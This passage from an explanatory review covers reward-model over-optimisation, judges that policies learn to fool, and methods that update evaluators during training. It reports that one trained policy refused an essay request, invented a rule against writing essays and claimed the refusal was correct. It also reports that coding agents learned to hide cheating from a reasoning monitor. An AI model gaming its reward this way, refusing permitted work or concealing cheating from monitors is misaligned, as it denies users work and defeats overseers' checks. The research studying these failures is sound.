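The gain falls to zero at twice the distance of the peak. For example, if $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the gain peaks at 1 when $d=2$, which corresponds to picking from about 150 responses. Picking from 60,000 takes 400 times as much computation and gives a gain of only 0.66.

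For reinforcement learning, the same calculation gives a peak of height $\beta d^*$ at $d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. The gain falls to zero at about $2.7d^*$.

Gao and colleagues chose these formulas to fit the data rather than deriving them from a theory. The one for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. But they chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

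They attribute the fall mainly to features that are a sign of quality in the training data but not outside it. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep giving higher scores as answers get longer.

One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten responses, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Among 100, it scored one about a tornado highest, and the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Among 30,000, the proxy's highest-scoring answer was a pothole. The gold model scored that answer at 0.55, higher than the sponge, so the gold model isn't a perfect substitute for a person either.

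### Larger proxies

Larger proxies produced better policies. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for proxies of every size, while $\beta$ was smaller for larger proxies. Training against any of the proxies therefore improved the policy at about the same rate at first, but the improvement lasted longer with larger ones.

The size of the policy mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy started better and gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting policy had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

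Mathematics problems have known answers, so researchers can check solutions without relying on a gold model, which can be wrong. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on school mathematics problems and rewarded them when a fixed judge accepted their solutions. The judges were general-purpose models that had not been trained as evaluators and did not see the correct answers. The table shows percentages for a 0.5-billion-parameter policy and three judges from the same model family, before and after 150 training steps. The last column uses training problems, with the final figure averaged over the last 50 steps, and the other two columns use new problems.

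| Judge size | Policy's correct answers | Answers the judge accepts | Wrong answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 33 → 9 | 68 → 100 | 45 → 99 |
| 3 billion | 33 → 25 | 57 → 91 | 27 → 86 |
| 7 billion | 33 → 33 | 47 → 58 | 16 → 47 |

The largest judge was the hardest to fool, but it still accepted almost half of the wrong answers by the end. It accepted one solution that correctly works out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures but then adds these up to 31 instead of 41.

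The small policy did not clearly improve when rewarded for correct answers either, so its lack of improvement with the largest judge may not be due to the judge. The comparison is more informative for a policy of 1.5 billion parameters, whose accuracy rose by 5.4 points when it was rewarded for correctness but did not clearly improve with any judge.

Factors other than size also affect how badly a judge is fooled. Two other judges of similar size but from different families accepted 76% and 89% of the small policy's wrong answers. Across 12 combinations of judge and policy, judges that were better at separating right from wrong answers at the start tended to be fooled less by the end.

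### More preference data

A proxy also needs enough labels. Gao and colleagues' proxies, whatever their size, were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Going through the same 2,000 comparisons four times hardly helped, but using 8,000 different comparisons clearly did. They found no simple formula for the effect of more data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ the allowed KL divergence and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of quality among responses, they prove that in a simplified model the gain is at most

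$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The idea behind the second limit is that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses. A policy with no information about other responses can't do better than choose the best relevant one among these, and the expected maximum of many normally distributed values grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

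The square root of the logarithm rises by only 40% as the number of comparisons grows from 600 to 300,000. The formula also implies that the safe KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling that number raises it by only about 0.7.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The peak gain followed the formula closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.992 for the smallest proxy, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well (0.990). They used 300 comparisons per prompt, so their datasets ranged from two prompts to 1,000. Some of the benefit of larger datasets may therefore come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons. They only selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy, and did not train one.

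### Fresh preferences for Llama 2

Developers can also replace the reward model before the policy has moved too far from its training data. Suppose that they divide a distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and train a new reward model before each. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, each round contributes $(d/k)(\alpha-\beta\log(d/k))$, and the total is

$$R = d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

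Compared with a single round, $k$ rounds add $\beta d\log k$. Five rounds add $1.6\beta d$ and ten add $2.3\beta d$, so the first few replacements help most. Gao and colleagues derived this formula but did not test it.

*Llama 2* (2023) describes this approach in practice. Meta's team collected human preferences in weekly batches while training its chat model, eventually gathering more than 1.4 million comparisons. Annotators wrote a prompt and chose between two responses from different variants of the model. Before each new round of training, the team collected preferences on responses from the latest versions, because a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on unfamiliar kinds of text. The team also kept older public datasets in the training data, partly to make the reward model harder to exploit.

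This produced five successive versions of the chat model. It is unclear how much of their improvement came from the fresh preferences, because each round also had more data and the team changed the training method after the fourth version.

The Llama 2 team also wrote that, all else being equal, a better reward model leads directly to a better chat model. Developers often rely on this when they choose a reward model by its benchmark accuracy.

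### Reasoning judges and answer-only judges

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested that assumption on creative writing. The researchers started with pairs of Reddit stories posted in reply to the same prompt, and treated the story with more votes as the better one. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 21,000 of these pairs to serve as the reference judge. They then used it to label about 22,000 other pairs, on which they trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

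Two kinds of judge were trained at each size. Answer-only judges were trained by supervised fine-tuning to name the better story immediately. Reasoning judges wrote out their reasoning first and were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for the correct verdict.

Each judge then supplied the preferences for training a policy with online DPO. The policy wrote two stories for a prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the policy trained on the resulting preference unless the two verdicts cancelled out. The stories always came from the current policy, so the judge had to evaluate text that its own earlier verdicts had shaped.

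Every ten steps, the researchers saved stories from the policy and had the reference judge compare them with stories from other points and other runs. They converted the results into Elo ratings, in which a lead of $D$ points means an expected win rate of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points corresponds to 64% and one of 300 to 85%. Ratings are comparable only within one set of comparisons.

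Reasoning judges were more accurate than answer-only judges on the fixed story pairs at every size, but they usually did worse when used to train a policy. The table shows how far ahead the answer-only judge's policy was at its best point.

| Policy size | Judge size | Lead with the answer-only judge (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | +113 | 43 to 176 |
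| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | +302 | 158 to 573 |

Answer-only judges won in seven of eight settings, and their average lead across all eight was 126 points. The interval for the gap excludes zero in five settings. However, the intervals account only for chance variation in the stored comparisons. Each setting had only one training run per kind of judge, so repeating the training could give different gaps.

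In one run, a policy of 4 billion parameters, trained by a reasoning judge of the same size, rose to 803 Elo with the reference judge after 320 steps, then fell to 501 by step 460. Between those two points, its rating from the training judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972. These ratings imply that the reference judge would prefer the earlier stories about 85% of the time, while the training judge would prefer the later ones about 72% of the time. The 501 figure is rough, since the policy was at 577 ten steps earlier.

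The researchers also saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points in its own training. Its accuracy on the fixed pairs rose from 79.2% after 250 steps to 82.3% after 300, but training with the 250-step version produced the better policy.

### Judges larger than the policy

In these experiments, making an answer-only judge larger than the policy it trained improved the results. With a policy of 4 billion parameters, the peak rating rose from 1,488 with a 4-billion-parameter judge to 1,549 with 8 billion and 1,719 with 14 billion. Among reasoning judges, however, the one with 8 billion parameters did slightly better than the one with 14 billion (1,507 against 1,451).

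A formula fitted to all 16 runs suggests that doubling the size of an answer-only judge adds about 136 points, and doubling the size of the policy adds about 176. The formula has six coefficients for only 16 results, so it summarizes these runs but is a weak basis for predicting others.

Larger policies peaked sooner when trained against a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The two smallest were still near their best at the end of training, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size had almost no effect on where the peak came, but they located the peak by KL rather than training steps and compared only two policies.

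### How good is the reference judge?

All these ratings come from a reference judge that is itself a trained evaluator. It agreed with readers' votes on 79% of new story pairs, but people wrote those stories, and the policies' stories became less and less like them. The reference judge is therefore subject to the same drift as the judges it is meant to check, and a fall in rating from 803 to 501 does not prove that human readers would like the later stories less.

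Highly rated writing could also be repetitive. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the answer-only judge's best policy began with the same line.

Raychev and colleagues asked a different model, with 235 billion parameters, to compare 80 pairs of stories from two of the settings. It preferred the story from the answer-only judge's policy in 42 pairs (52.5%), which is not a clear preference. This model came from the same family as the other judges, and the researchers did not ask human readers to compare the stories.

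The answer-only and reasoning judges also learned by different methods, so reasoning itself may not be the problem. Reinforcement learning rewarded only the final verdict, so a judge could have learned reasoning that gave the right answer on the training stories but failed on new ones.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) seem at first to have found the opposite in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained smaller judges to agree with the scores that gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model, gave to chatbot responses. They then used these judges to train policies, which gpt-oss-120b scored. Every policy trained with a judge without reasoning eventually got lower scores. Using larger judges of this kind, up to 14 billion parameters, raised the peak score and delayed the decline but did not prevent it. Policies trained with reasoning judges kept improving.

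The policies succeeded by using a trick. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits, one policy refused, made up a rule against writing essays, and added a note saying that the refusal was correct. All of the roughly 100 outputs the researchers inspected followed this strategy. The reference still gave such outputs high scores after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against these tricks. The strategy also earned high scores from GPT-4.1 on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark, where this 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5.

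The reasoning judges that produced these results had first learned to imitate the reference model's reasoning. Liu and colleagues also trained some judges by reinforcement learning alone, which is closer to what Raychev and colleagues did. A 4-billion-parameter judge trained this way agreed with the reference almost as well as one that had learned by imitation (0.851 against 0.859, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the scores of policies trained against it still rose and then fell, as they did with the judges without reasoning.

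In both studies, the judges most like the reference did best. Raychev and colleagues' reference was an answer-only model trained by supervised fine-tuning, as were their best judges. Liu and colleagues used a reasoning model as the reference, and judges that copied its reasoning did best. If a judge misses the same faults as the reference, it will train a policy with faults that the reference doesn't detect. This would explain the studies' opposite results even if neither kind of judge is better for human readers, but two studies that differ in many other ways can't confirm it.

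### Choosing an evaluator by its benchmark accuracy

Large differences in accuracy still matter. Training Raychev and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge raised its accuracy on the fixed pairs from 60% to about 83%, and raised its policy's peak from 542 to 803. But accuracy is a poor guide for choosing between evaluators that are already fairly accurate and differ by a few points, which is the usual choice on a leaderboard. In the *EVOLM* experiments, too, a judge's accuracy did little to predict how good a generator it trained.

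*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. The researchers then checked the judges' explanations against reference explanations written by Gemini 3 Pro. On one benchmark, RRM-32B gave a poor reason for 59% of its correct verdicts and Qwen3-14B for 40%. A judge might pick the more sympathetic answer but cite its bullet points as the reason, and a policy trained with that judge may then learn to write bullet points.

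Across seven judges, benchmark accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the trained policies. A stricter score, which counts a verdict as correct only if its reason is also sound, had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96. These figures depend heavily on one judge, RRM-32B. Without it, the correlations are 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score. Accuracy was therefore a decent guide to most of the judges but badly wrong about one, and a developer may not know in advance which one that will be.

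Training a judge only for correct verdicts can make its reasons worse. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, its accuracy on the same benchmark rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with poor reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. Rewarding correct verdicts and sound reasons together produced better policies at both sizes they tested. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar benefit, including a 7% improvement in creative writing on Arena-Hard. Human readers need to check that result, because Liu and colleagues' policy did so well on the same test by cheating.

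Training against a perfectly accurate reward model can still be slow. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while training also depends on how far apart they are. Suppose one reward model scores a policy's good answers 0.51 and its bad answers 0.50, and another scores them 0.9 and 0.1. Both rank the answers correctly, but the policy learns much more slowly from the first. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that low variance in the rewards slows training however accurate the reward model is. The variance depends on which answers the policy writes, so a reward model that works well for one policy can work badly for another, and no single leaderboard can rank reward models correctly for both.

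A developer could use benchmark accuracy to rule out weak evaluators, then train a small policy with each remaining one and have people compare each policy's responses from several points in training. The evaluator's scores can't show when to stop, because they keep rising after quality starts to fall. In Raychev and colleagues' eight settings, policies trained by reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training. That is about the average gap between the two kinds of judge, so stopping at the right time mattered roughly as much as choosing the right kind of judge.

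## Updating the evaluator along with the generator

Translation researchers retrain their metrics every year, and Singh and colleagues tried training old judges further on newer answers. Retraining between runs may be too slow for reinforcement learning, because a policy can learn to exploit a fixed evaluator within a single run. Several systems from 2026 therefore update part of the evaluator while the policy trains. ECHO updates the weights of a critic, DynamicRubric and RACE update the rubric, and EvoRS and HarnessRL update the wider set-up that produces the reward. In all five, the model that gives the scores keeps its original weights.

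### DynamicRubric

A criterion like "the answer is clear" stops being useful once all of a policy's answers are clear, because they all get the same score. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) describes a system that avoids this by writing a new rubric for each set of responses. It works in three steps:

1. The policy writes eight responses to a prompt.
2. A rubric generator reads the prompt and the responses, and writes yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 5.
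3. A verifier with fixed weights checks each response against each criterion.

A response's score is the weighted share of criteria that it meets. If $w_m$ is the weight of criterion $m$, and $v_m(y)$ is 1 when response $y$ meets it and 0 otherwise, the score is

$$E(y) = \frac{\sum_m w_m v_m(y)}{\sum_m w_m}$$

The policy and the generator both start as copies of Qwen3-8B and take turns training. The generator trains first, on responses from the current policy. One part of its reward measures how well its criteria separate those responses:

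$$R_{\text{separate}} = \frac{\sum_m w_m \bar v_m(1-\bar v_m)}{\sum_m w_m}$$

Here $\bar v_m$ is the share of the eight responses that meet criterion $m$. A criterion contributes the maximum, 0.25, when four responses meet it, 0.11 when only one does, and nothing when all eight do.

This reward would be the same if every yes became a no, so it cannot teach the generator which responses are better. The second part of the reward supplies the direction, using a dataset with seven ranked answers to each prompt. The generator does not see these answers. The verifier applies the generator's rubric to them, which gives scores $S_1$ (for the best answer) to $S_7$, and the reward is

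$$R_{\text{anchor}} = \sum_{i<j}\frac{\log\sigma(S_i-S_j)}{(j-i)\,2^{\,i-1}}$$

Each term is the Bradley-Terry log probability that the better answer wins. The denominator gives the most weight to neighbouring answers near the top of the ranking, so the pair ranked first and second counts 32 times as much as the pair ranked sixth and seventh.

In one example, two answers estimate the angular momentum of a hurricane, and the worse one assumes a rotation speed that is far too high. The untrained generator wrote general criteria, such as using the correct formula, and the answers tied at 15 points each. After training, it wrote more specific criteria, and the better answer won by 53 to 24. But none of the eight criteria shown in the paper tests whether the rotation speed is realistic. Most of them reward an answer for showing its assumptions and calculations, which a policy could learn to do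 without getting them right. The generator is also instructed to avoid criteria that need outside facts to check.

The table shows how Qwen3-8B performed after training with different rewards. Another language model judged the responses, and higher is better.

| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard 2 | WildBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 38.5 | 9.0 | 16.4 | 57.8 |
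| Nemotron reward model (70 billion) | 35.2 | 10.3 | 17.5 | 56.2 |
| Fixed rubrics from a 235-billion-parameter model | 58.5 | 15.7 | 25.2 | 61.6 |
| DynamicRubric (8-billion-parameter generator) | 67.1 | 21.0 | 30.7 | 64.3 |

DynamicRubric also came first when GPT-4.1 was the judge. Nemotron was more accurate than DynamicRubric on JudgeBench (66.0% against 57.4%) but produced a much worse policy, so benchmark accuracy was again a poor guide to training results. The table does not show how much the updating helped, because DynamicRubric also had the advantage of seeing the responses when writing its rubrics.

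A separate experiment tested the updating itself. The researchers trained the generator on the starting policy's responses and used it to improve the policy. They then trained one copy of the generator on the improved policy's responses and another on more responses from the starting policy. The copy trained on the newer responses gained more, and further training on the old responses could make the generator worse.

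Next, the researchers trained the improved policy further with either the first-round generator or the copy updated on current responses. The updated copy raised the policy's scores on all four benchmarks, and the first-round generator brought smaller gains. This comparison is less fair than the first because the updated copy had also trained for longer. The researchers did not train a policy with the copy that had continued on old responses, which would have been the natural control for the extra training.

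Tencent now uses a model trained with DynamicRubric to answer questions in WeChat's search, which handles tens of millions of requests a day. In a trial against the previous model, search volume, time spent and positive user behaviour all rose significantly. Tencent keeps the exact figures confidential.

### Timing the updates

DynamicRubric updates its generator on a schedule. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present RACE in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*. RACE updates the rubric generator when rewards no longer distinguish between responses. They first trained a model on the schedule used in *EVOLM*, which alternates between policy training and rubric training every 50 steps. Under GRPO, a group of responses with identical rewards gives the policy no training signal. In this run, the share of such groups stayed between 27% and 32% up to step 800, then rose to 44% at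 step 1,000. Each figure comes from only 100 prompts, but the rise is large enough that it is probably real.

Identical rewards can mean that the responses are nearly the same or that the rubric misses the differences between them. RACE compares the wording and meaning of the responses to tell these cases apart. It skips groups of similar responses and saves groups of varied ones for training the rubric generator. Rubric training starts when too many groups have rewards that are both high and nearly equal, and stops when the generator no longer improves. A frozen judge with 1.7 billion parameters gives all the scores.

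With RACE, the share of groups with identical rewards stayed at about 24%. The policy averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, including mathematics, programming and general knowledge, against 71.3 for *EVOLM*'s method. When Chen and colleagues kept RACE's sorting of groups but returned to fixed phases of 50 steps, the average fell to 71.3. Without the sorting, the policy trained on every group and averaged 70.8. The gain seems to need both parts, although differences of a point or two could partly be chance.

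### A frozen critic and an updated one

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, update the weights of a critic, a model that gives written advice. In their system, ECHO, the policy attempts a task and a fixed reward model scores the attempt. The critic reads both and writes eight separate diagnoses of what went wrong, and the policy tries again with each one. If the score goes from $s_0$ to $s_1$ on a scale from 0 to 1, the critic's reward is

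$$r_{\text{critic}} = \ln\frac{1-s_0+0.1}{1-s_1+0.1}$$

Late improvements earn more. Going from 0.10 to 0.15 earns 0.05, while going from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29. The policy and the critic train at the same time.

The researchers then repeated the training with the critic's weights frozen. The table shows scores for a 4-billion-parameter policy in four simulated environments.

| Environment | No critic | Frozen critic | Updated critic |
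|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.0 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 87.5 | 85.8 | 91.3 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 79.1 | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| DeepSearch (answering questions by searching) | 33.3 | 40.3 | 47.3 |

On average, the frozen critic was slightly worse than no critic (69.5 against 70.6). The same was true for a 7-billion-parameter policy. On WebShop, the frozen critic looked strong early in training, but then progress slowed and the updated critic overtook it. A developer who compared the two only in a short trial might have kept the frozen one.

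Li and colleagues attribute the result to a change in the policy's mistakes, from coarse errors early in training to subtle ones later. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe failed attempts from three stages of training and found that the typical failures shifted. But the shift was clearest on WebShop and DeepSearch, while the frozen critic lost the most on SciWorld, where early and late failures overlapped more.

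Another explanation is that the frozen critic had never been trained to give useful advice, since it appears to have been the original base model. A better test of staleness would have used a critic trained alongside an early policy and then frozen, like the old judges in Singh and colleagues' experiment.

### Changing more than the rubric

A better criterion may have little effect if the scoring method gives it too little weight. Suppose a generator starts inventing statistics. If the rubric produces a single overall score, a fluent answer may still score high even after a criterion about evidence is added. A separate penalty for invented statistics would lower the score reliably. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets a language-model agent revise the criteria, how each one is scored, and how the scores are combined.

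Every five training steps, the agent examines recent responses and their scores, diagnoses a problem and proposes several changes. EvoRS tests each change on the same responses. It adopts a change only if the change corrects the problem without disturbing scores that were already sound. Otherwise, it keeps the current reward system.

The table compares EvoRS with two methods that use fixed rubrics and two that update only the rubrics. Reward hacking is the percentage of outputs that contain tricks from a predefined list. Quality is the average score from three judge models.

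| Reward system | Writing quality | Writing, hacking (%) | Role-play quality | Role-play, hacking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.9 | 7.7 | 60.9 | 6.1 |
| Fixed general rubric | 56.3 | 13.8 | 59.9 | 7.4 |
| Fixed rubric for each prompt | 56.5 | 14.7 | 60.0 | 8.5 |
| Criteria added during training | 56.2 | 11.0 | 59.6 | 9.6 |
| Rubrics based on comparing responses | 56.4 | 10.1 | 58.6 | 8.8 |
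| EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5 | 65.7 | 5.3 |

EvoRS was the only method that reduced hacking below its starting level. Updating the rubrics alone limited the increase in hacking on writing tasks, but on role-play tasks it led to more hacking than either fixed rubric did. Quality improved a lot on role-play and very little on writing.

The researchers also used EvoRS's final reward system, unchanged, to train a new policy from the start. That policy scored 60.6 on role-play, 5.1 points below EvoRS and no better than before training. The final system was presumably suited to a policy that had already overcome its early faults. A developer therefore can't get the full benefit by copying the finished reward system from a previous run.

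HarnessRL, from Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), changes the rubric, the choice of training tasks and the hints that the policy receives. Its developers first compared the rewards from an ordinary training run with fixed rubrics to the rankings of Claude Sonnet 5, which saw no rubric. The reward gave equal scores to 27.6% of response pairs and disagreed with Claude's ranking on another 34.0%. HarnessRL adds hints to the prompt when no response meets a criterion, selects a task less often when every response meets the criteria, and rewrites any criterion that rewards something superficial.

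By the end of training, the reward matched Claude's ranking on 48.9% of pairs, compared with 38.4% for fixed rubrics. The policy also improved on tests that did not involve the training judge. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, accuracy on medical exam questions was 46.5%, compared with 40.5% for fixed rubrics.

### Shared shortcuts

The main objection to updating the evaluator with the policy is that both may learn the same shortcuts. If half of a policy's answers end with a confident summary that adds nothing, a rubric generator rewarded only for separating responses could write the criterion "ends with a clear summary" and earn the maximum reward of 0.25. The policy then learns to add summaries. Once every answer has one, the generator switches to another surface difference, such as headings, so the rewards keep separating the responses even though the answers don't improve.

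RACE is exposed to this problem. When a rubric fails to separate the responses in a group, RACE takes the highest- and lowest-scoring ones and rewards the generator for widening the gap between them in the same direction. If the old rubric preferred the worse response, training reinforces the mistake. If all the scores are equal, a fixed tie-breaking rule arbitrarily decides which response counts as better. The resulting rubrics still did better than *EVOLM*'s on RewardBench 2 (49.2% against 46.0%), so these errors didn't dominate, at least in a run of 500 policy updates.

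In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues argue that evaluators and policies that adapt to each other often develop shared blind spots. One of their main examples is a study of programming agents in which a monitor that read the agents' reasoning was good at catching cheating. Once the monitor was used in training, the agents learned to cheat without revealing it in their reasoning. This example shows a policy adapting to its evaluator, which can also happen when the evaluator is fixed. Another study in the survey found that repeatedly refreshing a reward model reduced over-optimisation only with certain update methods and certain choices of which data to carry over.

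The hacking rates from the EvoRS study are more direct evidence that an evaluator can change with the policy and still reward the wrong things. Both methods that updated only their rubrics ended with more hacking than before training.

### Safeguards against them

The developers tested three safeguards by removing them:

| Safeguard | Measure | With | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynamicRubric's ranked answers | Accuracy of the rubrics on six benchmarks | 58.1 | 56.9 |
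| EvoRS's option to reject all proposed changes | Role-play quality | 65.7 | 63.9 |
| HarnessRL's acceptance check | Policy's average on five outside benchmarks | 49.8 | 45.9 |

The small effect of DynamicRubric's ranked answers offers little reassurance, because the generator in that test trained on responses from a fixed policy, which could not learn to exploit a bad rubric. The risk of such exploitation should grow over many rounds.

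HarnessRL's check on proposed changes made the most difference. One model call proposes a change, and a separate step measures its effect on the current policy before accepting it. A rewritten criterion has to lower the scores of the responses that exploited the old one by at least 3.1 points out of 100, and still distinguish between responses. A higher reward doesn't count in favour of a new rubric, since an easier rubric would also raise it. Without the check, HarnessRL increasingly undid its own changes, and late in training reversals made up 14.1% of accepted rubric updates, compared with 1.6% with the check.

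However, the same base model, Gemma 4, diagnosed the failures, proposed the changes and gave the scores used to decide whether to accept them. If the model can't detect a fault, none of these steps is likely to catch it.

A hidden audit can reveal such a fault if it uses different information. Li and colleagues hid their list of hacking tricks from the agent that redesigned EvoRS's rewards, so the agent could not aim at those tricks directly. Wang and colleagues kept Claude's rankings from every part of HarnessRL. On 240 groups of responses, these rankings agreed closely with two human annotators' consensus (a Kendall's tau of 0.82). Both audits measured the results without influencing the training, and neither team tested what would have happened if the system had seen the audits. ECHO has no comparable protection. Its critic and policy learn from the same reward model, and its developers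 warn that both may learn that model's errors.

None of the five studies tested regular human labels, the most obvious way to keep an evaluator tied to human judgement. After training, HarnessRL's developers asked people to review 200 accepted rubric changes, and the reviewers judged that 82.5% addressed the problem the system had diagnosed. Tencent refreshes DynamicRubric's ranked answers in production but reports no separate results for this. Llama 2's team collected human preferences weekly but did not test their effect separately.

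### The case for a fixed evaluator

When an evaluator changes during training, its scores alone can't measure the generator's progress. On one HarnessRL task, a question about filter paper, the average reward fell from 100 to 32.8 between steps 130 and 260, while Claude's estimate of quality rose slightly, from 58.1 to 61.0. The rubric had become stricter over that period, so the lower reward was not evidence that the answers had got worse.

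Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, built a benchmark with a fixed evaluator so that scores from different months stay comparable. It tests whether chatbots give in to users who push for a false or flattering answer, and whether they still respond to the user's feelings. Every new chatbot is tested with the same 500 scenarios, simulated user and prompted judge, GLM-5.3-Flash. Replacing one of these can change the results. With a stronger simulated user, the same chatbots failed more often to respond properly to the user's feelings.

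Both the judge and the simulated user have open weights, and Pulipaka and colleagues distribute them in a container, a package that includes the software needed to run them. They write that this keeps the benchmark's dependence on the two models "fixed and reproducible". A company can change a commercial judge without telling its users, who might then mistake the resulting change in scores for progress in the chatbots. The container also guards against the kind of software differences that altered COMET's scores.

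A fixed evaluator can still become outdated, and Pulipaka and colleagues advise against using theirs to train a generator. A developer can update the evaluator used for training and keep a separate one fixed for measurement. If the fixed evaluator never supplies a reward, training does not directly reward the generator for exploiting it.

### Linking an old scale to a new one

Even an evaluator used only for measurement eventually needs replacing. A developer who has kept the old generators' outputs can score them again with the new evaluator, which puts every generator on the new scale. If some of the old outputs are missing, the developer can link the two scales using the remaining ones, which have scores from both evaluators.

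Take an invented example in which a developer has kept the outputs of chatbots A and B. The old evaluator gave them 60 and 70, and the new one gives them 50 and 65. Ten points on the old scale therefore correspond to 15 on the new one, and a new score $n$ converts to

$$\text{old-scale score} = 60 + \frac{10}{15}(n-50)$$

A new chatbot, D, scores 74 with the new evaluator, which converts to 76 on the old scale. That is 6 points above B's old score of 70. Without the conversion, the gain would appear to be only 4 points.

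Two chatbots always fit a straight line, so the developer needs at least a third to test the conversion. Suppose chatbot C got 66 from the old evaluator and gets 50 from the new one:

| Chatbot | Old evaluator | New evaluator | Converted to the old scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| B | 70 | 65 | 70 |
| C | 66 | 50 | 60 |
| D (new) | – | 74 | 76 |

The conversion is 6 points too low for C. Perhaps C flatters its users, and only the new evaluator penalises flattery. In that case, the two evaluators measure different things, so no formula can convert one scale exactly into the other. People could rate a sample of C's answers to find out which evaluator is closer to human judgement.

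D's converted score is also uncertain because D scores higher than any of the chatbots used to build the link. The developer could run both evaluators on new chatbots for a few months before retiring the old evaluator. If the old evaluator gave D only 71, D would still score higher than B, but by 1 point instead of 6. Only new human ratings could show whether the old evaluator was missing real improvements or the new one was overrating D.
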